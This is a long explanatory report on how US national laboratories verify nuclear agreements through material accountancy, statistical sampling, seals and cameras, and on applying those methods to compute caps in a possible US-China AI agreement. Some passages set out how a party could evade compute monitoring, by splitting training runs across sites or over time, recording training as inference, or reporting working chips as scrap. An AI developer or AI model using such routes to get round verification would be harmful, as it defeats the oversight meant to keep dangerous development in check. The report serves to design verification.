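# Arms Control Verification at the US National Laboratories and Its Use for AI Agreements

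## What verification is, what the laboratories do, and what an AI agreement would need checked

Arms control verification means judging whether the parties to a weapons agreement are keeping it. Modern verification developed around nuclear weapons, because a government could gain a great deal by secretly cheating on a nuclear treaty and rivals do not take each other's word. In the United States, the Department of Energy's national laboratories do much of the technical work. Their scientists build detectors, help watch for nuclear tests and train inspectors for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programs around the world. Researchers and AI companies have begun to propose agreements on advanced AI, and each side would need a way to know whether the other was complying. Whether the nuclear tools would help depends on what they can do and what inspectors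 would need to find out under an AI agreement.

### Monitoring, verification and safeguards

Monitoring means collecting evidence by any means an agreement allows, such as satellites, seismometers, cameras and visits. Verification means judging from that evidence whether a party is keeping the agreement. *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), a National Academies study by an expert committee, describes a process in which sensors and other sources supply data, analysts search the data for signs of forbidden activity, and officials use the analysts' findings to assess compliance. For example, if a treaty bans nuclear explosions and seismometers record a tremor, analysts may conclude that it was probably an explosion rather than an earthquake. People with political responsibility then decide whether that conclusion is strong enough to accuse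 another government of breaking the treaty. By these definitions, much of what is called AI verification technology is monitoring equipment.

Safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state declares its material and the facilities that handle it, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements, the operators' records and what they see on site. The term is narrower than verification, which also includes checking compliance with treaties that limit missiles.

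A declaration can be correct without being complete. Suppose a government reports 500 kg of plutonium at two sites. Inspectors can visit both and confirm the figure by measurement, but this would not reveal a third site that the government left off the list. To judge completeness, they need evidence from outside the declaration, such as satellite images, trade records or traces of material in the environment. The IAEA has to verify both correctness and completeness in states that have put all their nuclear material under safeguards. Completeness is harder to verify because no number of visits can prove that nothing lies elsewhere, so inspectors can only make concealment less plausible.

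### Who does what at the laboratories

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, runs the three laboratories that design and maintain US nuclear weapons: Los Alamos and Sandia, both headquartered in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, and Pacific Northwest, in Washington State, are not weapons laboratories but do much verification work for NNSA and other agencies. Weapons work and verification work support each other, since people who know how to make a bomb know what traces the process leaves. The laboratories described how they divide the work to the National Academies committee in September 2020, so the account is their own and several years old.

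Nearly all of the laboratories work on detecting nuclear tests. Sandia supplies optical sensors for the satellites that watch for nuclear detonations, and it researches ways to detect tests that are very small or that the tester has tried to disguise. Los Alamos also works on space-based sensors and does research on underground tests. Livermore models how explosions shake the ground and runs field experiments to check the models. It has also had leading roles in developing the monitoring network and on-site inspection methods of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions. Pacific Northwest measures minute amounts of radioactive material in a shallow underground laboratory, where the surrounding earth blocks most background radiation.

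Los Alamos has provided specialized training for the IAEA for more than 50 years, and Sandia has trained IAEA inspectors for decades. Oak Ridge has expertise in the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from uranium ore to reactor fuel and spent fuel) and simulates reactors and enrichment plants. In one Oak Ridge project, researchers use a working reactor and a neighboring processing facility as a test bed, and try to work out what the operators are doing from several kinds of outside signal and the operators' own declared data. An inspector at a data center would face a similar task.

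Some laboratory staff have worked under agreements with difficult counterparts. Livermore staff served with United Nations and IAEA teams in Iraq and North Korea, monitored Russian weapons uranium under a US-Russian transparency arrangement, and gave technical advice on the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear program. Sandia develops radiation detectors, tags and seals for present and future treaties and tests them in exercises with foreign partners. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) runs a five-day arms control course that includes hands-on work with verification equipment, a mock treaty negotiation and a verification exercise.

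Within NNSA, the Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation is responsible for this work. Two of its divisions matter most here, according to *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN)*, an entry in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's guide to US agencies relevant to AI. The nonproliferation and arms control division helps the IAEA and partner countries apply safeguards, strengthens export controls, and helps draft and implement treaties. The research division develops ways to detect foreign fuel production and weapons work, as well as the space-based sensors.

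The office has already moved some way towards AI hardware. According to its newsletter, NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), it is setting up a Microelectronics Export Controls Lab, in which the national laboratories will identify semiconductor technologies that matter for national security and pass their findings to the officials who license exports. The program is meant to keep chips from rivals, but the knowledge it builds up could also serve an agreement with one. The newsletter also reports that drilling through the wall of a finished nuclear facility to fit an IAEA camera could cost more than $100,000, which is why the office wants companies to plan for safeguards at the design stage. This may be relevant to plans for monitoring data centers.

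The National Academies committee found that responsibility for verification is spread over many agencies. NNSA's research office develops technology, the Air Force Technical Applications Center sets out its own needs for the next 20 years, and the State Department publishes a yearly list of what treaty verification requires. State Department officials told the committee that their list had largely failed to influence other agencies' research. The committee concluded that coordination depended heavily on personal relationships and that no one was producing a meaningful plan for the next 10 to 20 years. A government request for AI verification tools would enter the same system, and people disagree about where it should go.

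### Compute, and three kinds of AI rule

AI chips are processors that carry out very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Compute is the computing power used for AI, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations performed. A training run is the computation that produces a model, in which chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on a huge body of examples. Inference is the later use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Developers usually do both on the same kinds of chip. A set of chips may be running either one at any moment, and whatever it is running is called its workload.

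Proposed rules for AI fall roughly into three kinds. Governments could require developers to declare large training runs without limiting what they train. They could cap the compute used for training. Or they could commit to a practice, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. An inspector would need to check different things for each kind.

| Rule | Is the declaration correct? | Is it complete? |
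|---|---|---|
| Declare large runs | Did the declared run use as many operations as the developer reported? | Did any run above the threshold go unreported, at a known data center or a hidden one? |
| Cap compute | Did each known run stay under the limit? | Did anyone exceed the limit elsewhere, or split one run into several that each look small? |
| Test before release | Did the developer carry out the tests it reported, and on the model it then released? | Did it release a model that it never tested? |

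Evidence is easier to interpret under a cap than under a declaration rule. A run far above the limit always violates a cap, but it is lawful under a declaration rule if it appears on the list. However, a cap restricts what the parties can do, which gives them more reason to cheat. It also becomes less effective over time. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that as developers learn to train more efficiently, a run under the limit can produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent. He adds that neither rule covers the abilities a model gains at inference. Reasoning models, which spend more compute on each answer, can acquire new abilities without a new training run.

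A commitment to test differs because the inspector has to assess work and judgment as well as quantities. The laboratories already have some experience with testing. Since April 2024, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, NNSA and the laboratories have evaluated models from the AI company Anthropic, in a Top Secret setting, for any help they might give to someone seeking nuclear or radiological weapons. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, so that security agencies can assess their cyber abilities. Both arrangements are voluntary and involve a government examining its own country's companies, which is very different from one state checking another's.

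### The reference case

Daley offers a deliberately demanding example that is a good test of each part of the nuclear toolkit. In it, the United States and China agree that every AI training run above a set amount of computation must be declared in advance, and that nobody may carry out such a run unless the other side can monitor it. Daley doesn't specify the threshold, but suppose for illustration that it is 10^26 operations. If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 20,000 chips running continuously would reach the threshold in about 58 days, and 100,000 chips would reach it in under 12. Real runs take longer because chips never work at full speed throughout. To tell whether a run crossed the threshold, an inspector must therefore know how long the chips ran and whether they were all working on one job, as well as how many there were.

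In Daley's design, national law requires AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments receives a narrow set of those records, or reports drawn from them, and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If it finds a discrepancy, it requests managed access, which is a visit under agreed restrictions. The parties agree in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be.

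To check a single declared run, a monitor might want to know how many chips the site holds, how they are connected, how busy they are, what traffic passes between them and what the workload is. A large run can be observed because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power and cooling, and it leaves evidence before the model is finished. But the same cluster may serve commercial products one week and intelligence analysis the next, so inspecting it closely would reveal much to a rival that has nothing to do with the agreement. Daley expects this to be the central difficulty.

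The case also makes two assumptions that could fail. It includes only two countries, although a run could use chips or cloud services in other countries, and Daley says a real regime would need those countries too. It also assumes that both governments would rather have warning of each other's progress than be able to surprise each other. That is plausible if neither expects a short lead to turn into a lasting one. A government that did expect that, and thought it was ahead, would have little reason to sign.

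### Where things stood in early December 2026

By then the United States and China had not announced an agreement of this kind, and the arrangements they had announced included no published means of checking compliance.

The two governments held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration. The Asia Society analysis attributes this mainly to staffing, since generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the talks without the agencies that understand the models. A new dialogue came out of the Beijing summit of May 2026. In September, according to the White House fact sheet reproduced in part in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two sides formally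 set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI) and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, published before the November meeting in Shenzhen, describes an agenda of good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and alerting each other to serious incidents. The incident channel is useful, but each side chooses what to report through it.

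US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that Trump and Xi had also agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it will work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It would be hard to verify in any case, because the evidence would be inside each side's military command systems.

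The nearest thing to a checking mechanism is a domestic agreement. On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. The accord has no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On December 3 the companies agreed to have an auditor in place by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027 (CNA 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). An outside auditor is a step towards independent evidence, but each company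 hires its own, and the accord gives foreign governments no reason for confidence.

Demand for something stronger has come largely from inside the industry. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the world lacks such tools today, but they did not ask for a pause. They disagree about the tools, as comments collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* show. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good and signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. Another signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, went further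 in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models.

At the Shenzhen summit, however, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, according to VOA. Bessent said that US laboratories must keep their lead, and on November 16 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. Daley's bargain has most trouble attracting governments that intend to stay ahead. For now, researchers are continuing without the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from China and several other countries, examines how the aims of AI governance could become concrete, checkable claims. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and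 infrastructure, and cautions that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing.

### What could carry over

If an agreement like the reference case came about, the laboratories might contribute instruments, methods, people or working relations with foreign counterparts. These are worth considering separately, because one can transfer to AI verification even if another does not.

Some of the instruments are useless for AI, such as neutron detectors, which would measure nothing relevant in a data center. Seals could still be useful because they show whether someone has opened a container, regardless of what it holds. Methods may transfer more readily than instruments. Oak Ridge checks outside signals against declared operations, and the same reasoning would apply to a data center, though it would require different signals, such as power consumption. Daley similarly calls the whole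 comparison with AI "methodological, not strategic".

Laboratory staff have only part of the expertise that verifying an AI agreement would need. They know how to plan an inspection, try to defeat a seal and work beside a suspicious host, and several of the laboratories have strong computing groups. But private companies build the leading AI models and have much of the inside knowledge of large training runs.

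Working relations with the IAEA, with Russian counterparts and in the joint scientific work behind the test ban took years to form. An AI agreement would need such relations with China, but it is not clear which Chinese body would be the counterpart. The Asia Society analysis lists at least seven Chinese ministries and agencies with a stake in AI and finds that Beijing has yet to give any body clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models.

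## Accounting for nuclear material and accounting for compute

Material accountancy seems to be the easiest of the laboratories' methods to apply to AI. The operator of a nuclear plant measures and records how much material comes in, goes out and remains, and inspectors check whether the figures agree. Training a large model takes a roughly predictable amount of arithmetic, which requires chips and time, so inspectors could in principle keep similar records for a data center. In nuclear plants, the method works very well for objects that people can count but poorly for large flows of liquid and powder, and an AI agreement would have to account for something like both.

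### Balancing the books at a plutonium plant

The operator first divides the plant into material balance areas. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines such an area as one where the operator can determine the quantity in every transfer in or out, and can measure everything inside when necessary. An area might be a storage room, or the tanks and pipes in which a reprocessing plant separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. A state can ask for a special area around a step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can concentrate on what crosses the boundary.

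At intervals, normally once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory, which means measuring everything in the area. In the notation of the Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, the balance between two inventories is

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) equals PB + X − Y − PE, where PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the total received, Y is the total shipped, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. The book inventory is then 600 kg. If the operator measures only 570 kg, 30 kg is unaccounted for.

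Whether 30 kg should worry anyone depends on the form of the material. In an area that holds only countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other figure means that someone has made a mistake or something is missing. With liquids and powders, operators expect a nonzero MUF every year because scales and chemical analyses have errors and some material clings to the equipment. MUF can even be negative, meaning the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

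Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA measures this in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. Both figures allow for losses in manufacturing. Critics have argued that a skilled designer would need less than 8 kg of plutonium, but the unit can stay fixed because the physics of plutonium doesn't change from year to year.

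### How much plutonium a normal-looking balance can hide

The IAEA publishes the error it expects when operators close a material balance, which is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, and 1% for reprocessing. Each figure is the standard deviation of material unaccounted for (MUF), or the typical discrepancy that measurement error would produce with nothing missing. At a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, one standard deviation is 80 kg, which is already ten significant quantities.

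An inspector who sees a shortfall has to decide whether it is large enough to raise an alarm. A low alarm level leads to frequent accusations against honest operators, while a high one lets thefts pass as measurement error. Suppose the inspector accepts a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is missing. If the errors are normally distributed, the alarm level is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A real loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger to trigger the alarm 95% of the time. The total is about 3.3 standard deviations, which is 264 kg or 33 significant quantities.

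By the same arithmetic, a theft of only 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% rate when nothing is missing. At this plant, annual accountancy on its own is therefore close to useless for detecting the theft of enough material for a single bomb.

Real estimates are similar. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. With the same 1% error, Miller found that a loss would have to reach 246 kg to be detected. The figure is slightly lower because it implies that the plant handles about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, also reports that the IAEA once worked to a relaxed goal based on what the instruments could detect,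 and later dropped it. Some people saw this as a tightening of standards, but Lyman thought it might equally have been a way to hide how poor the instruments were.

He also argued that people had become more willing to tolerate false alarms since the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that safeguards should take advantage of this. At a plant of this size, however, allowing a 20% chance of a false alarm would cut the detectable loss only to about 199 kg. The IAEA generally prefers a much lower rate, such as 1%, to limit how many discrepancies its staff must investigate. At that rate, the detectable loss would be about 318 kg.

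### How plants narrow the gap

The uncertainty grows with the amount of plutonium that passes through between inventories, so closing the balance more often reduces it. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed records of material throughout the plant, including measurement errors, and shares them with the IAEA almost as they come in. About 154 kg passes through a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year each week. If the standard deviation is one percent of that, or 1.5 kg, then 3.3 standard deviations is about 5 kg, less than a significant quantity. Miller likewise concluded that weekly inventories could reveal a sudden loss of 8 kg at a large plant.

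Preparing, cleaning out and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so operators must estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while the process runs. Making these estimates more often does not by itself reduce their errors.

Slow theft is another problem. Someone who removed 1 kg a week would have 52 kg after a year, while each weekly balance looked ordinary. Inspectors can detect this by adding the weekly balances together if the errors are random, because random errors partly cancel. The standard deviation over the year would be about 11 kg, and a total loss of around 37 kg would stand out. But a badly calibrated instrument may read 1% high every week. Errors of that kind don't cancel, and if all the error were like this, the annual uncertainty would be back at 80 kg.

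The record at actual plants is mixed. In 2005 the operator of Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, discovered that a pipe feeding one of its measuring tanks had been leaking for months. The lost liquid contained an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. Four years earlier, staff from the operator and from Euratom, the European body responsible for safeguards there, had described near-real-time accountancy at Thorp as "fully operational". The accounts did provide the first warning, when the safeguards department noticed an odd difference between shipments and receipts. Lyman points out that the leak was by then about eight months old, and staff needed another month to be sure of it.

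At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, powder stuck to the equipment inside sealed cabinets. The operator and Los Alamos designed an instrument to measure the powder in place, but its error was about 15%. By 1994 some 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. A 15% error on that amount is about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. It wanted the operator to cut open the cabinets. The operator resisted until an advocacy group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by November 1996 the unaccounted-for amount was below 10 kg. The instrument had reduced the uncertainty, but resolving the discrepancy required taking the equipment apart, which the IAEA could not do without the operator's consent.

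Seals and cameras reduce how much inspectors need to remeasure by showing that nobody has touched the material since the last measurement. The designers of the safeguards at Rokkasho called open cooperation among the IAEA, Japan and the operator the most important factor in their success. Lyman infers that even a sophisticated system would probably fail with a hostile host. This is discouraging for an agreement between the United States and China, because neither side could count on such cooperation.

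### An account for chips and an account for operations

A ledger for AI would need to track the chips and, separately, what the chips did. The chips are easier to track because an inspector can count them, as with fuel assemblies. The number of chips present at the start, plus deliveries and minus departures, should equal the number present at the end.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number in a registry, recording each change of owner, and auditing at random. He adds that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas at least six manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear export control list. Inspectors could start the registry at the few factories that make the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements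 About AI Development*, describe a simpler system, which they say governments could start immediately if they allowed access. Inspectors would count the chips in each data center and install cameras to check that none leave.

The IAEA warns that a state may borrow nuclear material from one plant to fill a gap at another during an inspection, so it sometimes inspects several plants at the same time. Unique numbers that are hard to forge would help expose borrowed chips, because the same number would appear twice in the records.

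Chips are also harder to track than nuclear material in some ways. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, says uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. Smuggled chips would not set off a radiation detector at a border. Data centers also regularly discard chips that break or go out of date. Nuclear inspectors worry about unverified discards because an operator can use them to hide missing material, and a data center operator could do the same by reporting 1,000 working chips as scrap. The inspector would need to see the discarded chips or proof of their destruction.

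Counting operations requires an estimate:

operations = chips × speed × utilization × time

Speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilization is the share of that speed the chip sustains on a real job, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A chip with a speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilization completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the reference case, would take about 32,000 such chips over the same period.

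Newer chips are faster, so the same run needs fewer of them. The speeds below are round figures for illustration, not the ratings of particular products.

| Chip speed (operations per second) | Chips needed at 30% utilization | At 40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^15 | 43,000 | 32,000 | 26,000 |
| 2 × 10^15 | 21,000 | 16,000 | 13,000 |
| 4 × 10^15 | 11,000 | 8,000 | 6,400 |

An agreement would have to specify which speed rating counts, because many AI chips run roughly twice as fast when they use half as many bits for each number. Utilization is the larger source of error. If an inspector knew that 32,000 of the slower chips ran for 90 days, but knew only that utilization was between 30% and 50%, the total could be anything from about 0.75 × 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^26 operations, and the inspector couldn't say whether the run had crossed the threshold. That is an error of 25% in each direction,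 whereas plutonium accountants struggle with an error of 1%.

Counting time avoids some of this. The hours a chip's owner declares, plus the hours the chip was idle, must add up to the hours that passed. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers keep a registry of what their chips do, let a verifier check it, and show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

A site with 100,000 of the slower chips has 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. A secret run of 10^26 operations at 40% utilization would use about 69 million of them, so the inspector must account for at least 147 million, or 68% of the total. A cautious inspector would assume that a cheat could achieve higher utilization. At 60%, the secret run would need only 46 million chip-hours, and the inspector would have to account for 79%.

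Ruling out the secret run is much easier than the task at a reprocessing plant. A significant quantity of plutonium is about 0.1% of the plant's annual throughput, while the secret run is 32% of the computation the site can do in 90 days at the same utilization. Compute accounts that were 5% or even 10% wrong would still rule out the run.

That advantage disappears at the scale of a country. If a country has 10 million such chips and the cheat can take a whole year, the run occupies about 7,900 of them, or 0.08% of the country's capacity. Both this proportion and the result are almost the same as at the plutonium plant. If the accounts for the whole country had a standard deviation of 1%, a cheat would have to carry out about 41 secret runs of 10^26 operations before the inspector had a 95% chance of noticing, again with 5% false alarms. If the errors at 100 equal-sized sites were independent,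 they would partly cancel and the number would fall to about four runs. A shared error, such as a method that misclassifies one kind of training as inference at every site, would not cancel.

### Checking a random sample

Closing the balance on compute can expose a developer who leaves too many hours unexplained, but not one who records a training run as service to customers. Nuclear inspectors make the same distinction. A thief can leave the records accurate and hope that the shortfall passes for measurement error, or falsify the records so that they balance. The IAEA notes that inspectors can detect the falsification only by measuring the containers from which material was taken.

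Inspectors can't measure every container, so they choose some at random. The IAEA calculates how many with the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers, β is the inspectors' accepted chance of missing the theft, and D is the smallest number of containers a thief must empty to collect the target amount. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wants 8 kg must empty four. For a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container, inspectors must check 44 of the 100, and for a 50% chance they must check 16. A thief might instead take a little from many containers, so inspectors also make a few measurements precise enough to detect a small deficit.

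In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed random checks of AI chips. Belfield describes one version in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. The challenge is a puzzle that a chip can answer quickly only if it is free, so a late answer suggests that the chip is busy with work its owner may not have declared.

The mathematics is simpler for chips because there are so many of them. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a secret run, each random pick has a probability of 1 − f of missing it. The probability that n picks find at least one participating chip is

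1 − (1 − f)^n

If the run used 32,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, the share that took part, f, is 32%, and checking eight chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding one that the run used. If the same 32,000 chips were scattered among 3.2 million, f is 1% and the inspector needs about 300 checks. The IAEA's formula gives 10 and 300 for these two cases. For large numbers of chips, the number of checks needed depends on the share that took part and hardly at all on the total. Three hundred checks would be a very light burden for an entire country.

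However, sampling works only if the inspector can tell what a sampled chip did. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a falsified item from the chance of recognizing it. If a check recognized a participating chip only half the time, the inspector would need about 600 picks instead of 300. If it recognized one only a tenth of the time, the inspector would need about 3,000. The challenge that Belfield describes shows only whether a chip is busy, which means little in a commercial data center where most chips are busy all day. Scher and Thiergart, also citing Shavit, describe a stronger check in which the verifier reruns part of a declared job in a data center that both sides trust. Confirming a workload without exposing it is itself a hard problem.

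The evidence must also last until inspectors can check it. Plutonium stolen from a container in January will still be missing in March, but a chip used for a secret run in January may be processing customers' queries by then. The only remaining evidence of the secret run would be a log, if one was kept.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly flagged a compliant chip 1% of the time, 300 checks would produce three false alarms on average, and at least one would be very likely. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by drawing a further sample when an item looks wrong. An AI inspectorate would need a similar procedure, and rules on how much more access inspectors would get when a chip was flagged.

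Random checks cannot establish completeness either, since inspectors can sample only the chips that they know about.

### What compute does not leave behind

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use the nuclear precedent and lists the usual reasons for thinking AI too unlike nuclear technology for the comparison to help. Among them are that AI has many uses across the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that it develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. Objections to accountancy need to be more specific. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says that "software leaves nothing to weigh or count". This is true of models, but chips can be counted, and the article recommends tracking compute much as inspectors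 track nuclear material.

The difficulty is in accounting for the operations that chips perform to produce a model. The plutonium equation works because plutonium persists, so an inspector who doubts last year's figures can return to the vault and measure again. An operation on a chip is over almost instantly and cannot be counted afterward. Inspectors could take a closing inventory of chips but not of operations, so they would have no independent figure to compare with the books. They would have only traces, such as electricity bills and logs, and would depend on records made at the time and on whatever prevented the operator from altering them.

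A cheater could also split a large run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training, in which separate groups of chips work on the same model, could make this possible with perhaps 5,000 chips per site. Seven such sites would have enough of the slower chips for 10^26 operations in 90 days. Each would have far too few chip-hours to violate the agreement alone, so separate audits of all seven could find no violation. Scher and Thiergart therefore think it may be necessary to monitor even fairly small sites, and they would rather track chips than search for data centers.

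A developer can also get around the threshold by splitting a run over time, saving a partly trained model and continuing later. Three declared runs of 4 × 10^25 operations would each fall below the threshold, but if each starts from the model that the last one produced, the final model has been trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. This is similar to removing 1 kg of plutonium a week. An agreement could address this by counting all the operations in a model's history, but inspectors would then need to know which earlier models each model was trained from.

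A trained model also differs from plutonium in that it can be copied. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the store is 8 kg short, and the thief can use that plutonium in only one place. A model can be copied any number of times without an inventory coming up short, and a government that later gave up the chips could keep the model. Inspectors who account for compute can therefore detect the training of a forbidden model, but they cannot account for the model afterwards.

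### Why there is no fixed significant quantity for AI

A threshold such as 10^26 operations serves the same purpose as the 8 kg in the nuclear system, but it has a much weaker basis. Belfield explains that governments would do better to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but people often learn what a model can do only after developers have trained or even released it. Governments can measure compute in advance, so it serves as a proxy.

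People disagree about whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. Belfield writes that governments intended the 10^26 threshold to rise so that it would always cover only a few of the largest systems. In September 2024, he wrote that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, and cited a projection that runs of 2 × 10^29 operations, 2,000 times the threshold, would be possible by 2030. If the threshold stayed at 10^26, it would eventually cover many ordinary models.

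Baker and Daley have the opposite concern, that a threshold meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger must be lowered as better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halved every year. After three years, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take 1.25 × 10^25. About 4,000 chips of the slower speed could train it in 90 days, instead of 32,000, and with chips four times as fast, about 1,000 could. In a country with 3.2 million of the slower chips, inspectors would need to check about 2,400 at random, up from 300, for a 95% chance of finding one of the 4,000. The nuclear equivalent would be the amount of plutonium in a bomb falling from 8 kg to 1 kg in three years, with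 no improvement in the instruments used to measure it.

Baker replies that the parties can update the threshold so that it continues to cover high-risk development as algorithms improve. This is sensible, and an agreement could authorize a joint technical body to do it on a schedule, without a new treaty each time. But the body would have to know how much algorithms had improved, and companies keep their best methods secret. A government whose developers had found a way to train with much less compute would have good reason to say nothing while the threshold was too high. The body might learn of the method only when someone else discovered it. Each cut to the threshold would also bring more lawful runs and smaller sites into the system and make checking more expensive. Updating the threshold therefore handles published progress much better than secret progress.

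Heavier use of inference is harder to deal with, because revising a training threshold does not address it. As Daley points out, reasoning models can gain abilities without further training, so two governments could get quite different abilities from models with identical training totals. Some training now involves inference as well. After the main run, a developer may have the model attempt a task many times and then adjust it towards the best attempts. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference done for training, so an agreement would have to specify whether those operations count as training.

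A ledger of chip-hours could record inference as easily as training, but inference has no natural unit. A training run has a beginning and an end and produces a model, whereas inference is spread over many small groups of chips that answer unrelated requests. A country could get more ability from a model by running it for longer or on more chips, and no single job would look unusual. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may one day have to focus on inference, but they consider this difficult because the monitor would have to know about every copy of a model in use. They see promise in using strong security to keep a model inside one data center and watching that data center closely.

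## Seals, tags and continuous monitoring

Seals and cameras spare inspectors a fresh count at each visit by providing evidence that nothing changed while the inspectors were away, which arms control specialists call continuity of knowledge. Continuity of knowledge preserves the result of the earlier accountancy, including any errors. If an inspector measures 8 kg in a container that holds 6 kg and then seals it, an intact seal will not reveal the mistake. A broken seal does not prove theft, but the inspector has to measure the contents again.

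If the record of what chips computed has a gap, inspectors cannot fill it by measuring again, because past operations leave nothing to recount. Devices that monitor chip use would therefore have to work without interruption, a stricter requirement than nuclear monitoring devices usually face.

### Seals and cameras

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, and it carries a signature that is hard to copy, so a thief cannot simply replace it with a new one. In the 1980s Sandia National Laboratories developed seals for spent reactor fuel stored under water. An inspector lowers a reading head onto the seal, sends in a pulse of ultrasound and compares the echo with the one recorded at installation. Removing the seal destroys the pattern that produces the echo. According to *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), a special issue of Sandia's magazine, one version went into routine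 use in May 1988 at heavy water reactors of a type that Canada operates.

A broken seal doesn't show what happened, so inspectors often add cameras. In the late 1980s the IAEA had more than 200 film camera systems in use, each taking a picture about every 20 minutes for three months. Sandia's video replacement could store 26,000 pictures, enough for one every five minutes over the same period. It also authenticated the signal between the camera and the recorder, checking that the pictures came from the right camera and that nobody had altered them on the way. Without that check, a host could supply the recorder with old pictures of an undisturbed room.

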